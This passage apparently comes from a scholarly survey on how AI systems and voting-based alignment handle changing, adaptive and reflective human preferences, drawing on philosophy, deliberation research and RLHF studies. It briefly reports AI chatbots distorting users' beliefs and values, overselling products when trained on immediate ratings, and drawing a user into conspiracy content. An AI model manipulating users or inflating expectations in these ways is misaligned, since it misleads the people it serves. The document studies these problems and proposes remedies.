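That last result is weak evidence that people's values stayed the same. The classifiers assessed each conversation separately, so they couldn't detect changes in a person over weeks. They also relied on users showing that something had gone wrong, and someone whose values have changed may be content with the new ones. The rates are per conversation, so the share of people affected could be higher.

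Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. In this sample the classifiers did flag some distorted value judgements. Users rated conversations with distorted value judgements or actions well below average, often because they had come to regret what happened. A developer can therefore use ratings to detect influence that people regret, but not false beliefs they still hold.

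Developers don't have to train directly on high ratings, so these ratings do not automatically shape the next model. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over the user's judgement. Selecting replies this way neither increased nor reduced this behaviour much.

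### Whether changed preferences return as training data

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) came closest to observing the full feedback loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They suspected that models learn people's views, reinforce them and then learn the reinforced views, making opinion less diverse. Simulations can produce this result, but the team also looked for it in 837,989 real conversations on a website that offered access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

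The researchers measured the diversity of ideas in users' messages about morality, politics and religion, and checked whether it began to grow more slowly or fall faster whenever a new version of a model replaced the old one. On their main measure, this happened at all three replacements they could test. But over the whole period, diversity fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. A separate analysis followed the most active users individually. All six estimates pointed towards less diversity after new versions, but only two were statistically significant.

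People may have used the new versions for different tasks. The range of ideas in someone's messages also does not measure what she prefers. Qiu and colleagues did not trace changes in these users' views into the training of later versions. They call their evidence early-stage and want randomised trials with people.

None of these studies follows human participants through the whole feedback loop. In *PRISM-X*, people rated models trained on their own earlier feedback, but they hadn't used those models in between, and the researchers did not retrain the models on the new ratings. The companionship trial changed what people wanted, but nobody trained a new system on those changed preferences. Williams and colleagues retrained their models repeatedly, but on feedback from simulated users. A direct test would randomly assign people to one of two systems for several months, train a successor on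 each group's later feedback, and compare the successors.

Such a test could show how strong the loop is. Suppose a change in a system shifts its users' preferences, and training on those preferences then changes the system again by g times the original amount. If g stays the same in every round and lies between −1 and 1, the total change approaches 1 / (1 − g) times the original. The loop adds 25% to the original change when g is 0.2 and makes it ten times as large when g is 0.9. If g is 1 or above, the total change keeps growing.

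If g is negative, the loop partly corrects the original change. The companionship trial suggests that whether this happens could depend on what the developer measures. After a month, people found the warm systems less engaging but wanted AI companionship more. Training on their later engagement ratings would favour warmth less than training on their first ones, but training on their stated desire for companionship could make the next system even warmer.

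## Preferences adapted to bad circumstances

Poverty and discrimination also change what people want. People who cannot get something often stop wanting it. An adaptive preference is one that a person holds because her options are few or bad. Such a preference can be long-standing, firm and sincere, so a developer can record it accurately and still have reason to doubt that satisfying it would do her much good.

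The social theorist Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preferences" and explains it in "Sour grapes", his chapter in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). In the fable behind the title, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Under a rule based only on preferences, the fox loses nothing if someone else gets the grapes. But he stopped wanting them only because he could not have them, and Elster doubts that such a preference can justify denying him the grapes. Richard Holton describes the extreme case in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). If people's preferences adapted without limit, any outcome would satisfy them, so their preferences could not guide a decision.

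### Learning, planning and coming to terms

Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning. A farm worker who dislikes the idea of city life may come to prefer it after moving. If he has learned what the city is like, he should still prefer it after going back to the farm, but if he has only got used to it, his old preference should return. Elster treats this test as a useful sign rather than a definition, because an addiction can also outlast the circumstances that caused it.

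He also distinguishes adaptation from wishful thinking and from deliberately changing oneself, which he calls character planning. Someone who fails to get a promotion is thinking wishfully, and misreading the situation, if he tells himself that his superiors fear his ability. If he decides that the top job was never worth having, his preference has adapted. If he sets out to enjoy the free time that a lesser job allows, he is planning his character. Elster regards adaptation as a process that people are not aware of. It usually makes them think less of what they can't have, and often goes further than their circumstances require.

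*Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) shows that the line between adaptation and planning is hard to draw. Planning is conscious, but people come to want food and sleep without deciding to, and nobody thinks this makes them less autonomous. A planner acts on a preference about his own preferences, but so might an oppressed wife who suppresses her dislike of washing the dishes because she wants to be obedient, an example Colburn takes from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. Colburn's own test is whether the preference has an explanation that the person is necessarily unaware of. The fox could hardly go on finding the grapes sour if he saw that he did so only because they were out of reach. Someone who planned his character knows why he changed and can keep his new preference.

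Some adjustment to limits is plainly reasonable. A violinist who injures her hand and comes to love conducting has not obviously been cheated of anything. Sandven (1999), in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality*, denies that fitting one's desires to what is possible conflicts with autonomy or rationality in general. Other philosophers defend many adaptive preferences as fully rational and worth pursuing, and would separate these from the sour-grapes kind by asking how the person judges the preference. The violinist would pass that test, but so might the wife in Friedman's example, who approves of her obedience, because a person's judgement of her preferences can adapt along with them.

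### Contentment under deprivation

Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, considers people who have stopped wanting things they badly need, whereas Elster's fox only misses a treat. He writes that the downtrodden "come to lack the courage to desire" what luckier people desire confidently. They may still value these things, but they have lost hope of getting them and want to avoid disappointment. Sen concludes that the strength of people's desires is an unfair basis for comparing how well off they are.

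In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum describes women she met in India. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage, and seems to have thought of abuse as painful but part of a woman's lot. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln for less pay than men got for lighter work, and did not protest. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, malnourished women without a reliable supply of clean water did not consider their conditions unhealthy until a government programme encouraged them to question those conditions. They then became much more discontented and began to protest to the local government.

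A measure of satisfaction might therefore count the programme as a failure. Elster analyses a similar pattern in the Industrial Revolution. Suppose people rated life before it at 8 out of 10. Afterwards they want more, so they rate their new life at 6 and would now give the old life only 2. A rule that adds up satisfaction favours the old life by 8 to 6, although nobody living the new one would go back. A rule that uses only rankings cannot decide between them, because people in each period prefer their own way of life. Elster thinks that greater autonomy can sometimes justify a loss of satisfaction. He admits a gap in his argument, since some of the frustration may have come from unrealistic hopes, which are hard to separate from higher aspirations.

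Adapted preferences can pass every test of consistency. Jayamma would probably have given the same answer about her wages week after week, under any fair wording, and her behaviour would have matched it. Such preferences also meet part of the fixed-input assumption, because they exist before the vote and asking about them does not change them, but earlier decisions about who gets what have already changed them.

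Elster proposes a test: if a person is autonomous, changing which options are available should not reverse her strict preference between any two options. Losing the grapes may leave the fox indifferent between raspberries and strawberries, but should not reverse his ranking of them. A developer could run a version of this test by adding a much better response to a pair and checking whether raters reverse their ranking of the original two. But a reversal could also be an ordinary context effect, and seeing one better response is unlikely to change expectations formed over years of hardship.

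### How adding up satisfaction rewards high expectations

Suppose a new assistant answers 40% of questions correctly in each of two languages, which have the same number of speakers. Speakers of one language are used to good software, and speakers of the other are used to bad software. Each month of engineering work on either language raises accuracy in that language by 10 percentage points, and the developer has four months to divide between the two. People rate their satisfaction from 0 to 100.

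| Months spent on a language | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Satisfaction of those used to good software | 20 | 50 | 70 | **85** | 95 |
| Satisfaction of those used to bad software | 70 | **82** | 88 | 91 | 93 |

Total satisfaction is highest, at 167, when the developer spends three months on the first group and one on the second. An equal split gives 158. The groups start with equally good service, and they end with 70% and 50% accuracy only because one of them expected less. If both had the higher expectations, an equal split would be best.

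Giving priority to the least satisfied group doesn't help, because that rule also selects the division of three months and one. The lower of the two scores is 82 under that division and at most 70 under any other. Giving priority to the worst off protects deprived people only if the developer measures how badly off they are by something other than their own contentment.

Sen notes that choices, unlike strengths of desire, do not by themselves allow comparisons between people. Ballots are safer in this respect, because if each person has one vote, those who are content with little count as much as anyone else and can still vote for better service. But adaptation can also change how people rank the options, and a voting rule does not correct those rankings.

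### Adaptation in AI alignment

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) gives three objections to aligning AI with revealed preferences, meaning those that a system infers from people's behaviour. People want things that harm them, they want to control or hurt others, and they adapt their preferences to misfortune. He draws the third objection from Sen and concludes that AI could act on data that "reflects entrenched discrimination".

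Gabriel does not think better information would be enough. A system that acted on what people would want if they were informed and rational would have to correct the preferences it observed, and even well-informed people can have harmful aims. Aligning AI with people's interests, such as health, education and security, would depend less on what people have learned to expect. But it would not settle conflicts between people's interests, so he looks for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse.

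Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) extend these doubts to groups in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that combined preferences may not track people's welfare or what is morally acceptable. They propose aligning each system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and having everyone affected negotiate those standards. Negotiation has a similar weakness, though, because someone who has learned to expect little may also ask for little. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes preferences about work, care, obedience and standing up for oneself. People ask chatbots for advice on all of these, so a reward model could learn the same adapted preferences from raters' judgments of good advice. These arguments are conceptual, and how often this happens among real raters is an open question.

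### Whether to discount adapted votes

Philosophers who would give adapted preferences less weight disagree about what is wrong with them. On procedural accounts, such as Elster's and Colburn's, the problem is how the preferences formed. Elster concludes that "ethics needs history", because one cannot always tell from the preferences alone whether they have adapted. A ballot does not record this history, and raters cannot supply it by introspection if Colburn is right that people are necessarily unaware of what shaped their adapted preferences.

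Substantive accounts ask whether the preference serves the person's good. Nussbaum judges preferences against a list of central human capabilities, such as bodily integrity. She wants governments to guarantee these capabilities and leave people free not to use them. Serene Khader combines both kinds of test in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with basic flourishing, formed under bad conditions, and would probably change if the person could examine it under better ones. She wants development workers who suspect that a preference is inappropriately adaptive to discuss it with the people who hold it, since they may have good reasons for it.

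A list of human goods could also settle in advance much of what a vote is supposed to decide. This danger is smaller with Nussbaum's list, because she is mainly concerned with basic political principles. A list like hers could rule out advice to put up with violence, but it would leave how formal a chatbot should be to the vote.

Critics object that discounting adapted preferences silences the people it is meant to protect. If deprived people make up 30% of raters and the developer halves the weight of their votes, their share of the vote falls to about 18%. Nussbaum acknowledges that opponents call criticising women's existing desires undemocratic and ask who feminists are to tell other women what is good for them. She replies that intimidation can suppress even the wish for basic liberties, so refusing to criticise existing desires may serve democracy less well than criticising them.

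Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, objects instead that most of these preferences have not adapted at all. For Baber, a person prefers something if she is disposed to choose it when it is available and she is well informed. By that definition, Jayamma prefers a better job, because she would take one if anyone offered it. She stays at the kiln because it is her least bad option, and she doesn't waste energy on resentment. Baber adds that Nussbaum never discussed with the women what they believed their rights were. On this view, outsiders mistake a sensible response to bad options for damaged values.

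Baber is persuasive about Jayamma, but less so about people who would turn down a better option. Her objection also shows that discounting adapted preferences is risky, because deprived people may know more than those who correct them. If Jayamma advised another woman not to complain about her pay, she might be right about what happens to women who complain.

### Count, adjust or widen the options

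Suppose 100 raters compare two responses to a woman who earns less than men for the same work. A explains how to make a complaint, and B advises her to accept the situation. Forty-five raters prefer A and 55 prefer B, but 20 of those 55 have stopped minding unequal pay because they think nothing can change it.

| Treatment of the 20 votes | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as they are | 45 | **55** |
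| Give each a weight of 0.6 | 45 | **47** |
| Give each a weight of 0.4 | **45** | 43 |
| Exclude them | **45** | 35 |
| Widen the options and ask again, after which 12 switch | **57** | 43 |

Counting the votes as they are treats everyone equally and requires no judgement about anyone's inner life. But the assistant will then advise other women to accept unequal pay, partly because these 20 raters had to accept it, and such advice could help keep pay unequal.

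If the developer adjusts the votes, the result depends on the weight she gives the 20 adapted votes. B wins if that weight is above one half, and A wins if it is below. She also has to identify those 20 votes, which look the same as the other 35 for B. If she examines only the votes that seem bad for the voter, she will never question a vote for A, and all her mistakes will favour A.

Widening the options means giving raters a real alternative, or evidence that one exists, before asking again. The developer might tell them about a free legal service that has won such cases. On Baber's account this lets people show what they preferred all along, and on Elster's it can free them from adaptation, so the developer doesn't have to decide who is right. Elster suggests letting people try alternatives without committing to them, although he worries that constant experimenting would leave them with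 less settled characters.

Widening people's options risks becoming persuasion. According to Nussbaum, the women in Andhra Pradesh were happy with the improvements and would not have chosen to return to their old lives. That is weak evidence on its own, since Bob also approved of the conspiracy content once the AI system had drawn him in. But Bob loses his taste for it when the system stops showing it to him. By Elster's test, he had got used to the content without learning anything that would give his new preference more authority. The women, by contrast, would presumably keep protecting their food from flies if the programme ended.

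A developer could apply the same test to the people who are used to bad software. She would give them a better assistant for a month, ask them to rate the old one's answers again, then return them to the old assistant and ask for ratings once more. If their ratings fell and stayed low, they had probably learned that better answers were possible, but if the ratings fell and then recovered, they had probably just become used to the better assistant.

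Widening the options is the best of the three responses where it is possible, because it changes what people can choose without changing how much their votes count. But a developer can improve software much more easily than wages or courts. If complaints about pay fail where these raters live, telling them about a legal service gives them no new option, and they may be right to vote for B. If the service wins cases and they still prefer B after learning about it, the developer has little reason left to give their votes less weight.

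## First answers against considered ones

Raters who learn about the free legal service and then vote again replace their first answer with a considered one. A developer could extend this to every question and count only the preferences people hold after reflection. That would repair a voting model if reflection led each person to one answer. But if a person could reach different answers depending on how she reflects, whoever organises the reflection helps choose the result, just as whoever words the question does.

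### What people would want if they knew more

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, distinguishes actual preferences from informed ones. A person's actual preferences are those shown by her choices and statements. Her informed preferences are the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. In an essay in the same volume as Elster's "Sour grapes", Harsanyi also required that she reason with the greatest possible care and in a state of mind suited to rational choice. As a utilitarian, he wanted society to satisfy these corrected preferences as far as possible, excluding antisocial ones, such as those based on sadism or envy. His theory is therefore already a proposal to correct preferences before aggregating them.

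In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt described how the correction might work. A person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind, and her desire is rational if it survives. For example, a rater who likes confident replies might like them less after repeatedly seeing how often such replies were wrong. Brandt called this procedure cognitive psychotherapy, and he wanted it to rely on facts and logic, with no value judgements from the therapist.

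Peter Railton added a refinement in the 1980s. His character Lonnie feels ill while travelling and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, or that milk would make him feel worse and clear fluids would help. Railton asks what a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want. The two may need different things, since someone who knows everything has no use for advice or a medical textbook.

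In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied the same idea to a superintelligent AI acting for all of humanity. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision without helping him. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act where these extrapolated wishes agree.

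He names three problems that would each weaken the case for acting on the extrapolation. It has spread if it could come out in several ways, muddle if the person would complain whichever option she got, and distance if her present self would need long education to accept the result or could not understand it at all.

Yudkowsky would combine the results by weighing how strong and clear each preference is, not by majority vote, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. He would also require much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and would have the AI stop safely if people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate. This scheme requires comparing how strongly different people want things, and ranked ballots don't contain that information.

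### Whether an informed self can speak for the actual one

David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) questions whether anyone could be fully informed in the way these theories require. To compare two lives properly, the informed self would have to know what each is like from the inside. But not knowing the alternatives may be part of what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community, and someone who has lived many other lives can't have that experience. If the informed self lives one life at a time and forgets each before the next, it is unclear how she could compare them. Sobel also worries that a vastly better-informed self might see her actual life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that it was hardly worth living.

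In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati questions the authority of a person's fully informed self. What a person can appreciate depends on her character, and absorbing so much information would change it. The actual person may then have no reason to care about her informed self's opinion.

These problems are less serious for a developer than for a theory of the good life. A rater comparing two replies about a tax form needs a few facts, and she is still recognisably the same person after learning them. The problems become serious for questions such as how much people should rely on AI companions, because the answer depends on comparing whole ways of living.

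David Enoch raised a more basic difficulty in *Why Idealize?* (2005). We trust a working watch over a broken one because there is a correct time for it to show. Similarly, we usually prefer the judgement of an informed and calm person because it is more likely to be right. But on the theories Enoch criticises, what is good for someone depends on her own attitudes, so there is no independent answer that her informed attitudes could track more accurately. These theories therefore need another reason for replacing her actual attitudes with informed ones.

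Sobel later replied that information helps a person respond to what an option is really like rather than to a mistaken picture of it. Fred's case supports him, since Fred wanted the diamond all along. The reply justifies correcting beliefs about the options, but gives less support to making the rater calmer, more imaginative or more consistent, because each may alter what she cares about.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light for reasons that the present Carlsmith can't understand. The present Carlsmith would rather have happy puppies playing in the grass. By assumption, he would agree with the giant if he went through the same process, but he can't infer from this whether the process would reveal something precious or turn him into a stranger.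 A less exotic case is a novel that contains no false statements but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether reading it belongs to proper reflection, and she can't settle that from the facts alone.

Carlsmith considers three ways to pick the right process, and finds problems with each:

- Someone could specify it without consulting the person. Full information is the best candidate, but it leaves open how to settle conflicts among her values, and any further requirement, such as empathy or a cool head, is itself a value judgement.
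- The person could choose it. But she may be torn about how to reflect, or choose badly.
- Her idealised self could choose it. This is circular, and a process that brainwashed her could easily leave her approving of it.

He accepts that different processes might converge, or that some vagueness might not matter. Whether the processes converge is an empirical question that a developer can partly test. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism of corrected preferences in AI. Someone has to say what counts as full information, and a ranking of options does not specify this.

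### The same two arguments in a different order

People can reach opposite considered answers after hearing the same arguments. Suppose a rater compares two replies to a beginner's short story, a blunt one (A) and a gentle one (B). Let x be A's lead over B in her judgement, starting at 0. One argument is that writers need honest criticism, which raises x by 4. The other is that harsh criticism makes beginners give up, which lowers x by 4. She dismisses an argument if she already leans more than two points the other way, and otherwise takes it seriously.

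| | After the first argument | After the second | After hearing both again in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty first | 4 | 4 | **8** |
| Discouragement first | −4 | −4 | **−8** |

Either way, she can truthfully say she has heard both sides, and hearing them again makes her more certain. The order matters because the first argument changes how she receives the second. If she gave each argument its full weight regardless of what she already thought, she would end at 0 in both cases. Real people behave somewhat like this. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one for it and one against it. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing.

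Suppose that 40 of 100 raters prefer A and 35 prefer B whatever they hear, while the other 25, like her, choose according to which argument they hear first. A wins by 65 to 35 if everyone hears the argument about honesty first, and B wins by 60 to 40 if everyone hears the other one first. Randomising the order is a fair way to settle the vote and gives A about 52.5 votes on average, but that result is not evidence that the 25 really favour either reply.

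The developer can measure the problem by comparing the two random halves. A's share would be 65% in one and 40% in the other, so at least 25% of raters have a considered answer that depends on the order of the arguments. If the two halves agreed, she would have some evidence that reflection leads raters to the same answers in either order, at least for these arguments.

### Rating advice after seeing where it led

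The clearest practical success comes from giving people information about consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied chatbots that advise shoppers. Shoppers ordinarily give feedback at the end of the conversation, when their ratings depend on how well they expect the purchase to turn out. The chatbot's words shape that expectation, so training on these ratings rewards overselling. Their remedy, hindsight simulation, uses a model of the world to simulate the purchase and its outcome, which the evaluator sees before giving feedback. The simulation doesn't use the chatbot's claims as evidence, so training doesn't reward raising false hopes.

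A language model played both the shoppers and the evaluators during training. Liang and colleagues then tested the two resulting chatbots on 200 people, half using each version, across ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether the item met their requirements, and buyers could return it.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
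|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | **3.71** |
| Objective usefulness (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | **0.43** |
| Regret rate | 64% | **23%** |

Usefulness was −1 if the item lacked the required feature and 0 if the person bought nothing. A suitable item scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable item. The first ratings would have made the two chatbots look equally good, while the later ratings agreed with the objective measure.

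But the researchers told each participant what to look for, such as a television with 8K resolution. The experiment therefore fixed what people wanted and changed only what they believed, as in Fred's case. Their mathematical model also holds the user's preferences constant. Hindsight removes the reward for creating false expectations, but it wouldn't protect someone like Bob, whose preferences the system changed.

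The purchases were also imaginary, and people who didn't buy anything got no new information before rating the chatbot again. For a real chatbot, someone has to decide how far into the future to simulate, and the right time span may be different for buying a television than for ending a relationship.

### Asking which value is wiser

Many disputes about AI behaviour can't be settled by observing an outcome, such as a missing feature. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried to collect considered answers to such questions from 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics. The researchers object that a vote on values ignores the different situations in which values apply, and that it adopts the current majority view even though some people may have learned something the others have not.

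In the first of moral graph elicitation's two stages, a chatbot built on GPT-4 asked each participant how an AI should answer a difficult message, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot kept asking what the participant would attend to until it could write a "values card". Someone who began with a slogan might end with a card about helping the girl find people with more life experience.

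Participants then read three stories, also written by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. A new value is wiser in this sense if someone who adopts it no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered or balances the old one against something else. When a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one.

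The sessions, which typically lasted 15 minutes, produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages by their links. If people find A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then D inherits some of A's support. When participants saw where their own value ended up, 89% called its position fair.

Klingefjord and colleagues also report that the method moved values held by people with relevant experience up the ranking. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among participants who had considered or had an abortion. It rose in the PageRank order as more votes came in, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. However, this is only one value, and it appeared in about 13 of 60 conversations (22%).

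The graph contained only one small cycle, which might mean that people share a sense of which values are wiser, or that they agreed because the stories were good. The researchers had GPT-4 write each story so that the change would look like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. A stronger test would show other participants an equally well-written story in which the person changes in the opposite direction. If most of them approved of that change too, the arrow in the graph would reflect how the story was written.

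### Reflecting on one's own position

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) had raters do more of the thinking themselves. Thirty crowd workers rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a beauty advertisement. They then highlighted the passages that mattered to them and explained how their background, such as gender, class or ethnicity, had affected their view. The researchers call this reflexive annotating. They interviewed five of the workers afterwards.

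Some people reconsidered their first answers. One woman had called the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers would exclude bilingual people who were fluent in it. Others became more aware of what they didn't know about disability or racism. Arzberger and colleagues don't report how many people changed their minds, and their study had no comparison group that simply read the advertisements twice.

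The task took 32 minutes on average, which at £9 an hour comes to about £4.80 per person for two texts. It was also emotionally hard for some participants, who revisited painful memories or felt guilty about their advantages. A few wrote almost nothing, which the researchers interpret as a choice to withhold effort. If people who find the subject painful withdraw, the considered answers will underrepresent them. The prompts may also steer the result, because a rater who has just listed ways her gender affected her career is likely to look for unfairness to women. An earlier exercise that drew on lived experience similarly raised ratings of harm.

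### Reflecting with other people

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens answers a survey, receives balanced briefing material, discusses the issue in small groups with trained moderators, questions experts and then answers the survey again. In 2019, a deliberative poll called America in One Room brought more than 500 registered voters together for a long weekend. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. The organisers also surveyed a control group that stayed at home, so the week's news is unlikely to have caused such changes.

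A weekend with travel and moderators is expensive, so researchers have tried to automate part of the process. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an AI mediator in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of a small group in the UK each wrote an opinion on a political question. One model drafted possible group statements, another predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule used these predictions to pick a winner. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

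In experiments, the 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups often moved towards a shared position. Members never had to talk to one another, which reduces some kinds of social pressure. But everything they read about the group's common ground came from a system that chose statements by how much it predicted members would approve of them. Members could have agreed because they learned from one another's views or because the wording appealed to them.

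### How discussion can make a vote more coherent

Changes in preference can also help a voting rule. Majority voting sometimes produces a cycle, in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, so no option beats all the others. For example, 100 people might be deciding whether a chatbot should answer questions about drug doses in full (A), answer them with warnings (B) or refuse (C).

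| Ranking | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A over B over C | 35 | 35 |
| B over C over A | 33 | 33 |
| C over A over B | 32 | 14 |
| C over B over A | 0 | 18 |

Before the discussion, A beats B by 67 to 33, B beats C by 68 to 32, and C beats A by 65 to 35. A standard reward model would not show this cycle, because its ranking follows Borda scores. Those scores put A just ahead of B, by 0.51 to 0.505, although 65 people prefer C, in which the chatbot refuses, to A.

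The cycle depends on the 32 people who want refusal most and warnings least. During the discussion, 18 of them come to see the question as one of caution. They still want refusal most, but now prefer warnings to a full answer. B then beats A by 51 to 49 and C by 68 to 32, although nobody has changed their first choice.

The new rankings are closer to single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that each person likes an option less the further it lies from her favourite in either direction. With three options, this means nobody ranks the middle one last. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if everyone's ranking is single-peaked along the same line and the number of voters is odd, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. In the example, the share of people who fit the line from A to C rises from 68% to 86%, which is already enough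 to end the cycle.

Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested whether this happens in practice, in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). They compared the rankings that participants in deliberative polls gave before and after discussion, measuring the largest share of people whose rankings fitted a common line. This share generally rose, and it rose more on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who seemed to have learned more. People did not generally come to agree on the best option, so the change wasn't just a side effect of consensus. List calls this meta-agreement, where people agree on what a question is about but still disagree on the answer.

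This is good evidence against treating every change of preference as damage. A defender of the fixed-input assumption would have to prefer the first profile because it came first, even though it contains no majority winner. But the organisers may have supplied the shared line through their briefing material. Material that presents drug advice as a matter of caution will lead people to rank the options by caution. Material about equal access to medicine could produce a different line with a different option in the middle, so the vote would be coherent in both cases but the winner might differ.

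### Who guides the reflection

Discussion can also push people in one direction. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie recruited about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Participants discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions only with people from their own city. Opinions within the groups became more extreme and more uniform, even when participants gave them privately afterwards. Deliberative polls reduce this risk with mixed groups, moderators and confidential questionnaires. A developer who recruits like-minded raters and lets them talk would probably make the bias in her sample worse.

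Using an AI to guide reflection brings back the influence that reflection was supposed to correct. Conversation with AI can change people's attitudes substantially, and an AI guide can respond to each person's stated reasons. The risk is greatest when the guide comes from the same developer as the system being discussed. For example, a chatbot that helps raters think about how much warmth a chatbot should show has its own level of warmth, which could influence their answers. The developer could randomly assign raters to guides from different companies, or to a human moderator, and check whether their considered answers differ.

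A few hundred people may reach a careful conclusion that baffles the millions of users who have to live with it but never took part. In Yudkowsky's terms, the answer has distance from those users. Publishing the reasons would reduce that distance, as long as users can follow them and find them convincing.

### When the first answer should count

More thought doesn't always bring people closer to what they like. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to rate five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who just tasted the jams correlated at 0.55 with those of expert tasters. Among students who analysed why they liked or disliked the jams before rating them, the correlation was 0.11. In a later experiment, Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home, and those who had analysed their reasons were less happy with their choice a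 few weeks later. Listing reasons seems to draw attention to features that are easy to put into words.

When raters judge whether a reply sounds rude or is pleasant to read, their first answer is usually the better one to count. Users will have that reaction just as quickly, and a rater who has talked herself out of it no longer represents them.

The considered answer should take priority when the first answer rested on a mistake that matters by the rater's own standards, as with Fred's box or the television without 8K. The developer can check this by showing the rater the fact and asking whether she wants to withdraw her first answer. If she still disagrees after hearing the correction, her first answer should stand. Yudkowsky takes the same view of ordinary dealings between people, where he thinks our habit of interfering for others' own good is too strong to trust.

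The choice is harder when people change their minds because of an argument about values. The considered answer has a stronger claim than the first if raters reach it regardless of the order of the arguments and who guides the discussion, and still hold it some weeks later. If it fails those tests, the developer has no good reason to prefer it to the first answer.

The reasons raters change their answers can decide a vote. Suppose 100 raters first prefer A to B by 56 to 44, and 12 of them switch to B after reflection, so that B leads by 56 to 44. If eight switched because they learned that A contained a factual error, and four because of which argument they heard first, counting only the corrections gives B a win by 52 to 48. If four switched because of the error and eight because of the order, A wins by 52 to 48. A developer who records only the final answers can't tell these two situations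 apart.

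## Voting rules for preferences that change

The winning system may change what people want after a vote, however carefully they reflected beforehand. Another repair for voting models is therefore for the developer to choose a voting rule that takes into account how each result will change the next set of ballots, instead of looking for a final preference profile.

### A vote as one step in a longer process

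Parkes and Procaccia built such a model from a Markov decision process, the framework that Carroll and colleagues later adapted for one person. Each state is a whole preference profile, and each action is the election of one option. A policy therefore assigns a winner to every profile, which makes it a voting rule. The new part is each voter's transition model, which gives the probability of every ranking she might hold after the vote, given her present ranking and the option that won.

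The planner, who chooses the voting rule, also needs a reward function that scores each choice of winner in each profile. The planner maximises the total discounted reward over an endless series of votes. A reward t votes from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Parkes and Procaccia give two example reward functions. One gives a reward whenever the planner's favourite option wins. The other rewards consensus, giving a reward only when the planner elects an option that beats every rival by a majority.

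The first of these would elect the favourite every time, whatever the voters preferred. Parkes and Procaccia therefore add conditions from social choice theory, such as never electing an option when every voter prefers the same alternative. Their algorithms find the policy with the highest total reward among those that meet the chosen condition.

The calculation can become enormous because m options and n voters give (m!)ⁿ profiles, or about 60 million for three options and ten voters. Parkes and Procaccia had in mind the campaigning group MoveOn, which had more than five million members. To reduce the calculation, they sort voters into types whose members share a transition model. The planner then needs to know how many voters of each type hold each ranking, but not which ones. If all ten voters are of one type, the 60 million profiles reduce to 3,003 cases. With two types of five voters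 each, they reduce to 63,504.

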